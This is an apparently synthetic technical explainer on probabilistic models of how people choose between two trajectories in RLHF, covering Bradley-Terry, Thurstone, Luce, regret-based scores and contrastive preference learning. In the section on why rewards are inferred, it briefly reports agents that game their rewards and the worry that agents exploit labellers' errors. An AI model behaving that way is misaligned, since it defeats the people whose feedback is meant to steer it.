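# Probabilistic models of how people choose between two trajectories

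## What is modelled when a person chooses between two trajectories?

In machine learning, a choice model is a formula for the probability that a person shown two pieces of behaviour prefers one to the other. Researchers use such formulas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train a program on people's judgements of what it does. The behaviour can be a robot's movements, a few seconds of a video game or a chatbot's reply. People only have to say which of the two they prefer, and the program has to infer what they want from many such answers. Since people make mistakes, hesitate and change their minds, the formula has to account for error as well as preference.

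*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons made by contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. In one task, a contractor saw two video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated one-legged robot called the Hopper. The written instructions asked for the clip in which "better things happen". They said that the robot's centre should move to the right, and that moving left was worse than not moving at all. If the two robots were roughly level on that, the one whose centre was higher was better. The contractor pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up arrow for a tie or the down arrow for "can't tell", and did not score the robot or explain what it did wrong. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand answers.

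### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a robot, a program) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the terms with a thermostat. The state is the situation at one moment, such as a room temperature of 65°F. The action is what the agent does in that state, such as turning the heater on or off. The reward function assigns a number to each step. In this example, the reward is 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of a 70-degree target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state.

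The sequence of the thermostat's states and actions over a day is a trajectory, and a continuous stretch of that sequence is a segment. The Hopper clips showed segments, and across the robot tasks 1.5 seconds of film covered between 15 and 60 steps. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes a discount factor in the sum, a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The same sum over a segment is its partial return.

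For example, in thermostat segment A the room is at 66, 69, 70 and 71 degrees over four steps, so the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1 and the partial return is 3. In segment B the temperatures are 64, 67, 69 and 70 degrees, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the partial return is 2.

A person who compares A with B sees the temperatures but not the rewards. Their recorded answer is the preference label. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) write the label as a pair of numbers: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.5, 0.5) for no preference. Each item of data consists of two segments and a label. Christiano and colleagues also stored ties as (0.5, 0.5), but left "can't tell" answers out of the data.

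### Why infer a reward from choices?

Designers need comparisons between trajectories when they cannot write down the reward function themselves. A thermostat's reward function takes one line. For a robot that scrambles eggs, as Christiano and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to build the function from sensor readings, and a rough version often produces behaviour that earns the reward but that nobody wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases from the literature in which agents accumulated intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, or left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

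Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from demonstrations instead of comparisons. But somebody has to be able to give the demonstration, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human's. A learner also struggles to do better than its demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Comparing two trajectories takes less skill, since a person who could never steer the Hopper through a backflip can still see which of two attempts came closer.

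Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially in the robot tasks. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to judge step by step, but a learned reward function can score all of it. The function may still be wrong. A reward function fitted to human judgements would reproduce the errors in them, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that an agent may learn to exploit such errors.

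### What happens when two answers conflict

In the simplest choice model, the person makes no errors and always picks the trajectory with the higher partial return. Christiano and colleagues use this rule to define what it means for a reward function to generate someone's preferences.

Suppose a person picks A over B on Monday but picks B from the same pair on Thursday. The errorless rule then requires A to have a higher score than B and B to have a higher score than A, which is impossible for any reward function. The same contradiction can arise without a repeated question if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

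A conflict over one pair affects the whole comparison of reward functions. Candidates are usually compared by their likelihood, the probability of the recorded answers if that candidate were the true reward function. If the answers are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor per answer. Under the errorless rule, each factor is 1 if the answer agrees with the candidate and 0 if it does not, so a single conflict makes the likelihood zero for every candidate. A reward function that matches 999 answers out of 1,000 then ranks the same as one that matches none.

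People often contradict their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot replies that draw on a user's personal history, ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Someone who chooses their preferred reply with a fixed probability p, independently each time, repeats their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. If all pairs are equally hard, the result is roughly what we would expect from people who go against their usual preference one time in five. Some of the ten may also have changed their minds over the three days, and we cannot tell that apart from error using these figures.

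*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same annotator gave to similar prompts and responses, and counts two scores as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. The typical annotator routinely produced such gaps, not just a few careless ones. Some of the gaps may have had good reasons, since the prompts and responses were similar but not identical.

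People also disagree with each other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds disagreement in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies in the MultiPref dataset, where each pair has four annotations, and in 24% of the 12,000 pairs in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Two people who disagree may both be reporting their own tastes accurately. But a single reward function fitted to their pooled answers can't represent both tastes, so the difference between them appears in the model as noise.

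When a labeller is reliable, noise can be ignored, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite more direct methods for that case. Most work on RLHF does not assume that labellers are reliable.

### The general formula

The usual remedy is to let the higher-scoring segment win most of the time instead of always:

P(A over B) = logistic(β[S(A) − S(B)])

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0.

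S is the score that the model gives to a segment. It is often the partial return, though Knox and colleagues argue for negated regret. Regret is the expected return that a segment's decisions lose compared with optimal ones. The logistic curve is the link function, which turns a score difference into a probability. Other curves can be used, and the logistic one came to RLHF from older work on choice in psychology and economics. The noise depends mainly on β, the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly score differences affect the choice. Some models add a slip rate, ε, which is how often people give the opposite of the answer they intended, regardless of the scores.

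An equivalent formula is e^(βS(A)) / (e^(βS(A)) + e^(βS(B))). Dividing top and bottom by e^(βS(A)) gives the logistic version. This is the Boltzmann model, in which an option's probability is proportional to e raised to β times its score. With two options, it has the Bradley–Terry form.

With partial return as the score, the two thermostat segments have scores of 3 and 2. The difference is 1, and everything else depends on β:

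| β | P(A over B) | Times B wins in 1,000 choices, on average | Chance of the same answer on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 450 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 269 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 7 | 0.99 |

At β = 0 the person chooses either trajectory with equal probability, and as β grows without limit the model approaches the errorless rule. The 68% agreement in the chatbot retest would correspond to a value of about 1.4 for β times the score difference.

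A probabilistic model allows for conflicting answers. If the probability of choosing A is 0.73 at β = 1, the probability of choosing A on Monday and B on Thursday is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. A candidate reward function loses some likelihood for each answer that goes against it, but it can make up the loss by fitting other answers better.

Only the difference between the scores matters, so 103 against 102 gives the same 0.73 as 3 against 2. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so Knox and colleagues mostly leave β out and let the size of the rewards serve the same purpose. The formula also predicts more errors when the scores are close. At β = 1, people choose B 27% of the time when the difference is 1, and about 5% of the time when it is 3. The chatbot retest is consistent with this, since people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6%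 of those marked "slightly better". But the two groups had only 46 and 29 answers, so the gap could be chance.

### Generating choices and inferring rewards

Researchers run this formula in two directions. To generate choices, they start from a known reward function. A program computes the scores 3 and 2, uses the formula to get 0.73, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and records A if the number is below 0.73. This simulated chooser can make thousands of comparisons in the time a contractor needs for one.

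To infer a reward, researchers treat the scores as unknown and look for a reward function that makes the recorded answers probable. If a person picks A in 73 of 100 showings, the formula puts the score difference at about 1 when β is 1, and at about 0.2 when β is 5. Scores of 3 and 2 fit the choices as well as scores of 103 and 102, because only the difference affects the probability. In practice, each pair is usually shown only once, but many segments share similar states and actions, so an answer about one pair is also evidence about the scores of others.

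*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for comparing learning algorithms, does both in one study. It uses simulated choosers, partly because real people are too slow and partly because their reward functions are unknown. A simulated chooser's reward function is known, so the researchers can use it to measure how well the trained agent performs. One of the choosers draws its answers from the formula with β = 1. The algorithms infer rewards with a formula of the same form, but without information about what kind of errors the chooser makes.

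Christiano and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Wilson and others in which the "human" answers were random draws from the study's own statistical model. When the same formula both produces and interprets the answers, a good result is evidence that the fitting works, but not evidence about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated chooser, which always picked the segment with more reward, but they ran those tests alongside tests with human contractors, whose answers are the relevant evidence for claims about people.

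Knox and colleagues separate two questions more strictly than most researchers do. The first is which choice model would be most informative if people followed it, which they can settle with proofs and simulated choices. The second is which model people come closest to following, and they collected human preferences to study it.

### Replies from a language model as trajectories

Much of today's RLHF trains language models, and the formula applies to them with little change. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, the prompt is the state and the model's entire reply is one action. The reply does not determine the next prompt, so the trajectory ends after that single step, and its score is one number for the whole reply.

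A language model's reply can also be described more finely, as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is then an action, and the state is all the text before it. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write the choice formula both ways, with one reward for the complete reply and with a sum of rewards over its tokens. The two versions give the same choice probability if the token rewards add up to the reward for the whole reply. Both descriptions are widely used, according to *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training language models.

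When a person compares two replies, both answer the same prompt and are complete, and one may be much longer than the other. By contrast, the robot clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments generally began in different states and stopped mid-movement, so a person comparing them might care about where each robot started and where it was heading.

The single-step picture fits less well when a language model works as an agent. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes trajectories in which the model's outputs, such as calls to a software tool, alternate with feedback from the environment over many turns, and the only reward comes when the task ends. A person comparing two such runs is in much the same position as the contractor with the Hopper, but has much more to watch.

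## Why is the choice probability usually a logistic curve?

Any curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1 and treats A and B alike could serve as the link function. Since the 1920s, researchers have derived the logistic curve in several ways, each based on different assumptions about the person choosing.

### Thurstone's normal noise

The oldest of these derivations led to a slightly different curve. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He knew that the same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He explained this by proposing that each specimen's impression on the judge fluctuates around a usual value, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment.

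In the notation used here, the impression of A is S(A) plus noise, and the impression of B is S(B) plus noise. Suppose the noise is normal (bell-shaped), with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation r. The difference between the two impressions is then normal too, with mean S(A) − S(B). A wins whenever the difference is positive, so

P(A over B) = Φ([S(A) − S(B)] / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B))

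where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Thurstone wrote the law the other way round, to get from an observed proportion to a difference in scores. Statisticians call a model with this link function a probit model.

The correlation r covers anything that moves both impressions together. For example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, and the shared increase cancels out when one impression is subtracted from the other. Contrast lowers r, because an unusually good specimen can make the other look worse.

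In Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, every specimen has the same standard deviation σ. If the specimens are uncorrelated, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.41σ. If someone prefers A in 73% of showings, then since Φ(0.61) ≈ 0.73, A's score is higher by 0.61 × 1.41σ, or about 0.87σ.

Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing on which impressions are normally distributed, so he was not claiming to have discovered that they are. He reported that the results agreed closely with the data and suggested that others try different distributions.

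### Strengths and Luce's axiom

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on a similar problem in the 1920s, that of rating players from tournament results. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula for paired comparisons in 1952. Each option has a positive strength v, and

P(A over B) = v(A) / [v(A) + v(B)]

With strengths of 20.1 and 7.4, A wins 73% of the time. These strengths are e³ and e², which match the thermostat scores of 3 and 2 at β = 1. Writing v as e^(βS) gives the Boltzmann model. If S can be any number that fits the choices, this only changes the notation, because every positive number is the exponential of some real number. If S already has a meaning, such as partial return, we also assume that strength grows exponentially with it.

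In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition, his choice axiom, under which such strengths must exist. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) states the axiom for any menu of options and any smaller menu inside it. The probability of choosing A from the larger menu must equal the probability that the option chosen from the larger menu is also in the smaller one, times the probability of choosing A when only the smaller menu is offered.

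For example, suppose people offered A, B and C choose A or B 80% of the time, and people offered only A and B choose A 75% of the time. The axiom then requires people to choose A from all three 60% of the time (0.80 × 0.75) and B 20% of the time. The ratio of A choices to B choices is 3 to 1 with or without C, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*) gets from strengths to exponentials by assuming that the odds of A against B are an unknown function ψ(d) of only the score difference d. The odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials, e^(βd) with β above 0. Odds of e^(βd) are equivalent to a probability of logistic(βd). The proof needs at least three options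 to choose from because it multiplies two ratios to get a third.

### Gumbel noise

Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions also produces the logistic curve if the noise follows a different distribution, the Gumbel, which has a single peak and a long right tail. A draw from it falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Economists use the term "random utility model" for models that add random noise to a fixed score.

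Suppose that a person picks A when βS(A) + X_A is greater than βS(B) + X_B, where X_A and X_B are independent Gumbel draws. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, uses the fact that a Gumbel draw can be written as −log Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1. Taking exponentials of both sides, with v = e^(βS), turns the condition into

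Y_A / v(A) < Y_B / v(B)

This is a race between two waiting times, in which A finishes at rate v(A) and B at rate v(B). The density of A finishing at time t is v(A)e^(−v(A)t), and B is still running at that time with probability e^(−v(B)t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives

P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ v(A) e^(−[v(A) + v(B)]t) dt = v(A) / [v(A) + v(B)]

which is logistic(β[S(A) − S(B)]). In other words, the difference between two independent Gumbel noises has a logistic distribution.

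It isn't obvious why a person's errors would follow a Gumbel distribution. The largest of many random draws often has roughly this distribution, and Pitis mentions that repeatedly taking the best of several noisy estimates might produce such errors. But he presents this only as a possible explanation that still needs a justified model of the noise.

Yellott gives a different argument. Suppose a person can choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If they are instead offered ten identical copies of each and can still choose only one drink, it seems reasonable that their chance of choosing coffee should not change. Yellott proves that, if each option has independent noise of the same shape, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every number of copies.

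Several noise distributions give exactly the same logistic curve for choices between two options. The Gumbel distribution does, as does its mirror image, which has its long tail on the left, and Yellott shows that others do too. When people also choose from sets of three, the Gumbel is the only noise distribution that agrees with Luce's axiom.

### Maximum entropy

The logistic curve can also be derived from an inference problem, without assuming noisy impressions. Suppose we know the score of every option and the average score of a person's choices, but nothing else about how they choose. A cautious guess is the most spread-out set of probabilities that gives that average, where spread is measured by entropy, −Σ p log p.

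To maximise entropy with the average score fixed, we add a multiplier β for the average and another, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each option to zero gives

−log p − 1 + βS + λ = 0

so p is proportional to e^(βS), which is the Boltzmann model. A higher required average means a larger β. Pitis traces this route to work in information theory by Shore and Johnson, who derived entropy methods in 1980 from requirements of consistent inference.

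With a single pair, though, the average score alone determines the probabilities. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, and the average is 2.73, the person must choose A 73% of the time. Entropy matters when there are more than two options, or when one β has to apply to many pairs. In the second case, we can fix β and find the probabilities that maximise the expected score plus entropy divided by β. With the same scores and β = 1, always choosing A gives 3, a coin flip gives 3.19, and choosing A 73% of the time gives the maximum, 3.31.

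The logistic curve can also be derived in other ways, including from the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time until it triggers a choice. Pitis takes the agreement between so many derivations as a sign that the Boltzmann form is structurally important. The agreement is weaker evidence about how people choose. Luce's axiom and independent Gumbel noise are equivalent once there are three or more options, so they shouldn't count as two separate reasons. Pitis also uses his axioms to say how an artificial agent should choose, which he contrasts with Luce's aim of describing human choice.

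### How far apart are the logistic and normal curves?

If we divide the score difference by about 1.702 before applying Φ, the normal curve comes as close as possible to the logistic curve, and the two probabilities never differ by more than 0.01. The table shows how often the lower-scoring option wins when β = 1.

| Score difference | P(A over B), logistic | P(A over B), scaled normal | B wins in 10,000, logistic | B wins in 10,000, scaled normal |
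|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 2,689 | 2,784 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 | 474 | 390 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 67 | 17 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.999999 | 3 | 0.01 |

The choice of curve hardly matters in ordinary comparisons. Luce published a table in 1959 showing how close his model's predictions are to those of Thurstone's, and Yellott calls them "virtually identical". Yellott also cites paired-comparison data from a 1969 paper by Dawkins, which both models and a third of Dawkins's own fitted very well.

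The logistic and normal curves give very different probabilities for rare errors. At a score difference of 5, B wins about four times as often under the logistic curve as under the normal curve, and at a difference of 8, more than 200 times as often. A single answer that goes against a large score difference is therefore much stronger evidence against a candidate reward function under the normal curve. A careless labeller can easily give such an answer, so using the wrong curve can affect the learned reward.

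The logistic curve is used partly because it is convenient. It has a short closed-form formula, unlike Φ, and it makes the log-odds of the choice equal to β times the score difference.

### What the model forbids

Log-odds are proportional to score differences, so they add up across pairs. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each pair has odds of about 2.7 to 1, so A must beat C with odds of about 7.3 to 1, a probability of 0.88. The model cannot represent someone who makes the first two choices at those rates but picks A over C only 70% of the time.

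The same restriction has a version in terms of cycles, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call the Luce Product Rule:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

The left side is the probability of the circular preference A over B, B over C and C over A, if the answers are independent. The right side is the probability of the reverse circle. In the example both are about 6%. So under the model, people can contradict themselves in a circle, as long as both directions are equally likely.

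Psychologists and economists also use two looser conditions. Both start from cases where A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** A also beats C at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities.

If the first two probabilities are both 0.73, a value of 0.60 for A over C satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one. A value of 0.80 satisfies both conditions but contradicts the logistic model, which requires 0.88.

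Any model that passes a score difference through one fixed, increasing curve satisfies both conditions, so a violation would count against the normal curve as much as the logistic one. Telling the two curves apart requires comparing their numerical predictions, and Yellott gives the rule for each. If A is chosen over B with probability 0.73, and B over C with the same probability, the logistic curve predicts 0.88 for A over C, the normal curve predicts 0.89, and Dawkins's model predicts 0.85. Even if we knew the first two probabilities perfectly, we would need about 4,000 answers to the third comparison before the standard error fell to half the gap between the logistic and normal predictions. Researchers who show each pair once are therefore unlikely to detect this difference directly.

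### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and people usually tell it with a red bus and a blue bus. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer's version uses a red bus, a yellow bus and a train. A traveller might choose each option half the time from every pair, because they hardly care which bus they take and are evenly split between either bus and the train. When all three are available, the traveller may well choose the train more often than either bus, perhaps half the time, with the buses sharing the rest.

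Luce's rule cannot produce this pattern. If the two options in every pair are chosen equally often, the rule gives all three options equal strengths, and so each is chosen one third of the time. Painting a bus a different colour would therefore take travellers away from the train. This doesn't contradict Yellott's drinks example, because he copied every drink the same number of times, whereas here only the bus has a copy.

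Gumbel noise explains the extra probability. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a University of Chicago handout, points out that the largest of several independent Gumbel draws also has a Gumbel distribution. Two equally good buses therefore behave like one bus whose score is higher by log 2 at β = 1. In effect, the traveller gets two independent chances to like a bus more than its score suggests. But someone in the mood for a bus would like both of them, so the two noise terms should be correlated.

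The axiom can also fail when none of the options is a copy of another. Pitis describes a chooser whose value for option a is 2 or 5 with equal probability, and whose value for b is independently 0 or 4 with equal probability. The chooser picks whichever is higher, so a beats b in three of the four equally likely cases. If we add an option c that is always worth 3, a wins in two cases, b in one and c in one. The ratio of a's probability to b's drops from 3 to 2 because the noise in the values has the wrong shape for the axiom to hold.

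Pitis thinks the axiom suits options that are independent. A designer can then add or remove actions without readjusting the agent's relative preferences among the others. As a test, he suggests checking whether the log of two actions' probability ratio changes when other actions are added or removed.

His example of a bad fit is a language model choosing among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann model gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one different reply 9%.

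A remedy from economics is the nested logit model, in which a person first chooses between groups of similar options and then within the chosen group. It has one parameter for the choice between groups and another for the choice within them. If the two are equal, the paraphrases get 91%, as before. If the first is half the second, they get 76%, and as the first approaches zero, their share falls towards 50%.

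### Near-duplicates among trajectories

The difficulty is worse for robots, because nearly every trajectory has near-duplicates. A robot arm can shift its path by a millimetre, or a tenth of a millimetre, and each version counts as another option. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two equally good routes to a goal, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. The Boltzmann model gives the left route a probability of 0.5. If two more routes are added on the right, close to the existing one and just as good, the probability of going left drops to 0.25.

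They tested this prediction in an online study with 80 participants, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with one left route, one right route and an obviously bad route that served as the check, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right. Given the first group's preference, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% of its 37 members did.

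Their alternative, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar material around it:

p(trajectory) ∝ e^S / (total similarity to all available trajectories)

Similarity is greatest for trajectories with identical features, such as average distance from an obstacle, and falls off along a bell-shaped curve as the features differ more. In the grid study, each right-hand route has three routes in its neighbourhood, counting itself, so it gets a third of its usual weight. Together the three weigh as much as the original right-hand route, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The observed 41% is statistically compatible with that prediction but not with the Boltzmann prediction of 23%. With only 37 people, the margin of error is around 16 percentage points either way, so the study is better evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for the exact form of LESS.

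The crowding also affects what a robot infers from a demonstration. When a person demonstrates a path in a dense region, the Boltzmann model counts many good alternatives, so the robot learns too little from the demonstration. A path squeezed between two obstacles has few neighbours, so the robot learns too much from it. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, and inference worked better when it used the model that had generated the data.

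Results with a real robot arm were mixed. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, and the researchers repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative paths. When they used one demonstration at a time, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model in two of the three tasks, mainly when the samples were small. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. LESS also measures similarity with a list of features, and the robot's list may differ from what people notice.

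### Which objections survive with two options?

In most work on RLHF, people see only two options at a time. Luce's axiom then places no restriction on a single choice, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out, because there is no third option to add or remove. The problem with the buses and the train doesn't arise either. A traveller who is equally likely to choose either option in every pair fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with three equal scores, and the model fails only when all three options are offered together.

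LESS gives the same logistic formula when A and B are the only options. A is as similar to B as B is to A, so both weights shrink by the same factor, which cancels out. The evidence from the grid study and the robot arm concerns choices from larger sets, so it doesn't count against the formula for a single pair.

With two options, the axiom also gives no reason to use the logistic curve in particular. Pitis notes that any increasing function of the score difference satisfies it, including Thurstone's normal curve. The problem with near-duplicates can also return when scores learned from pairs are used to choose among more than two options. If a language model uses these scores to choose among 11 replies, with probabilities proportional to e^(βS), the ten paraphrases together still get 91% of the probability, even though nobody compared more than two replies at a time.

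The restrictions across pairs apply in full, since they concern separate comparisons of A with B, B with C and A with C. They can fail if some segments are harder to judge than others, which Thurstone allowed for with separate standard deviations. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C, a confusing clip. Thurstone's formula then gives 92% for A over B and 63% for B over C, but only 74% for A over C. Strong stochastic transitivity fails, and no model with one fixed curve can fit these probabilities, even though the person applies consistent scores throughout.

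The similarity of the two clips in a pair can also affect the choice probability, through Thurstone's correlation r. Two clips of nearly the same movement are easy to compare, because a viewer who misjudges one will probably misjudge the other in the same way. If the scores differ by 0.5 and both errors have a standard deviation of 1, the better clip wins 64% of the time when the errors are independent and 87% of the time when their correlation is 0.9. A logistic model with a single β gives the same probability in both cases.

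## Which property of a trajectory does the person compare?

The formula for P(A over B) works with any score S, so it doesn't specify what people compare in two segments. They might add up the rewards they see, judge the agent's decisions, guess where the agent is heading, or mostly remember a single moment, such as the agent falling over. Researchers have turned each of these ideas into a score, and the scores sometimes predict different choices.

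### Partial return

Most work uses partial return:

S = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Some versions include a discount factor, γ. This score asks little of the person, who only has to recognise what is good or bad in the clip itself and give every step equal weight. They don't have to think about what would happen next.

Comparing partial returns causes problems in tasks where most steps earn the same reward. As Knox and colleagues point out, the reward in chess or football can stay constant until the game ends. A chess move that gives away a queen then has the same partial return as a move that captures one, so the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Two segments that stop short of the goal both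 have a partial return of 0, even if the agent moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other.

### Regret

Someone who prefers the agent moving towards the goal is thinking about future rewards. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state, V*, is the total reward an agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. Q* is the total it can expect if it first takes a particular action and then acts as well as possible. The advantage of the action, A*, is Q* − V*. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so it measures how much expected reward the action loses.

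Suppose an agent has to walk to a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. Five steps from the goal, V* is −5. A step in the wrong direction gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent six steps away, so Q* is −7. The advantage is −2 because the agent takes two extra steps, the wrong one and the one back.

For tasks without any randomness, Knox and colleagues define the regret of a segment as

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

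The brackets contain the reward the agent received during the segment plus the most it can still receive afterwards. The score is the negated regret, so the person is more likely to choose the segment with less regret.

Segments A and B both start five steps from the goal. In A the agent takes two steps towards it, and in B it takes two steps away.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| V*(start) | −5 | −5 |
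| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V*(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial return model gives A a probability of 0.5. The regrets differ by 4, so the regret model gives it 0.98 at β = 1. The starting distance doesn't affect regret here. An agent that starts 50 steps away and takes two steps in the right direction also has a regret of 0.

We can rearrange the definition to see how the two scores relate:

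−regret = partial return + [V*(end) − V*(start)]

The regret model keeps partial return and adds the change in the agent's prospects. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a car near a brick wall. One segment ends just before a speeding car crashes into the wall. In the other, a car that was heading for a crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash costs 100, a scrape costs 1 and nothing else matters. The partial returns are 0 and −1, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return. But its prospects have fallen from 0 to −100, giving it a regret of 100. If the other car could not have done better than a scrape, its regret is 0.

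### Good luck after a bad decision

This definition of regret can give the wrong result when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $1 million. Buying it loses $1 on average, so the best decision is to keep the money. If someone buys a ticket and wins, their partial return is 999,998, compared with 0 for someone who bought nothing. The formula above gives the winner a regret of −999,998, as if buying the ticket were better than the best possible decision.

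Knox and colleagues therefore give a general definition, which takes the luck out by judging each action on its expected result:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

Under this definition, buying the ticket has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses, and keeping the money has a regret of 0. At β = 1, the model gives a 73% chance of preferring the segment in which the person keeps the money. In tasks without randomness, the two definitions agree. In the walking example, segment B has two advantages of −2, which add up to a regret of 4.

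Many people would prefer the segment with the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that their training or the question's wording and layout can influence which one they judge. If people judge outcomes, the earlier formula may describe their choices better even in a task with randomness, because it includes the effect of luck and still counts the segment's start and end states.

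### When partial return and regret agree

The two models give identical probabilities if the task has no randomness, both segments start in the same state and both run until the task is over. No reward comes after the end, so V*(end) is 0 for both, and V*(start) cancels when we subtract the scores. For example, if two agents walk from the same place to the goal, one in six steps and the other in eight, the scores differ by 2 in both models.

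A pair of chatbot replies meets these conditions if we treat each reply as a single action that ends the task. Both scores then give the same choice probability. The probabilities can differ in a longer conversation, where a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a better answer later. Christiano and colleagues' robot clips mostly don't meet these conditions, so the two models can give very different probabilities for them.

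Partial return and regret each score a trajectory by summing one number per step. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) write both scores as a single model, S = Σ g(step), where g is the reward under partial return and the advantage under regret. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether a g fitted to people's choices is a reward or an advantage.

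### Contrastive preference learning

Regret is harder to calculate than partial return. V* and Q* depend on the reward function, so each new candidate reward function requires working out the best behaviour again. Hejna and colleagues say this is why earlier methods that used regret had only been tried in simple grid worlds. Their method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), scores a segment by its discounted sum of advantages without calculating V* or Q*.

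It relies on a version of reinforcement learning called maximum entropy, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. When the agent takes action a in state s, the bonus is −α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that its policy gives to that action and α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy, π*, then satisfies

π*(a|s) = e^(A*(s,a)/α), so A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

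Replacing the advantages in the choice formula gives

P(A over B) = logistic(α[Σ_A γᵗ log π*(a|s) − Σ_B γᵗ log π*(a|s)])

where Σ_A and Σ_B add up the steps of each segment. In words, people prefer the segment whose actions an ideal agent would be more likely to take. Suppose α and γ are both 1, and an ideal agent would take each of A's two actions with probability 0.8 and each of B's with probability 0.2. The two segments then have weights of 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04, so A wins 94% of the time. The only unknown in the formula is the policy, which CPL fits directly to the recorded choices without learning a reward function first.

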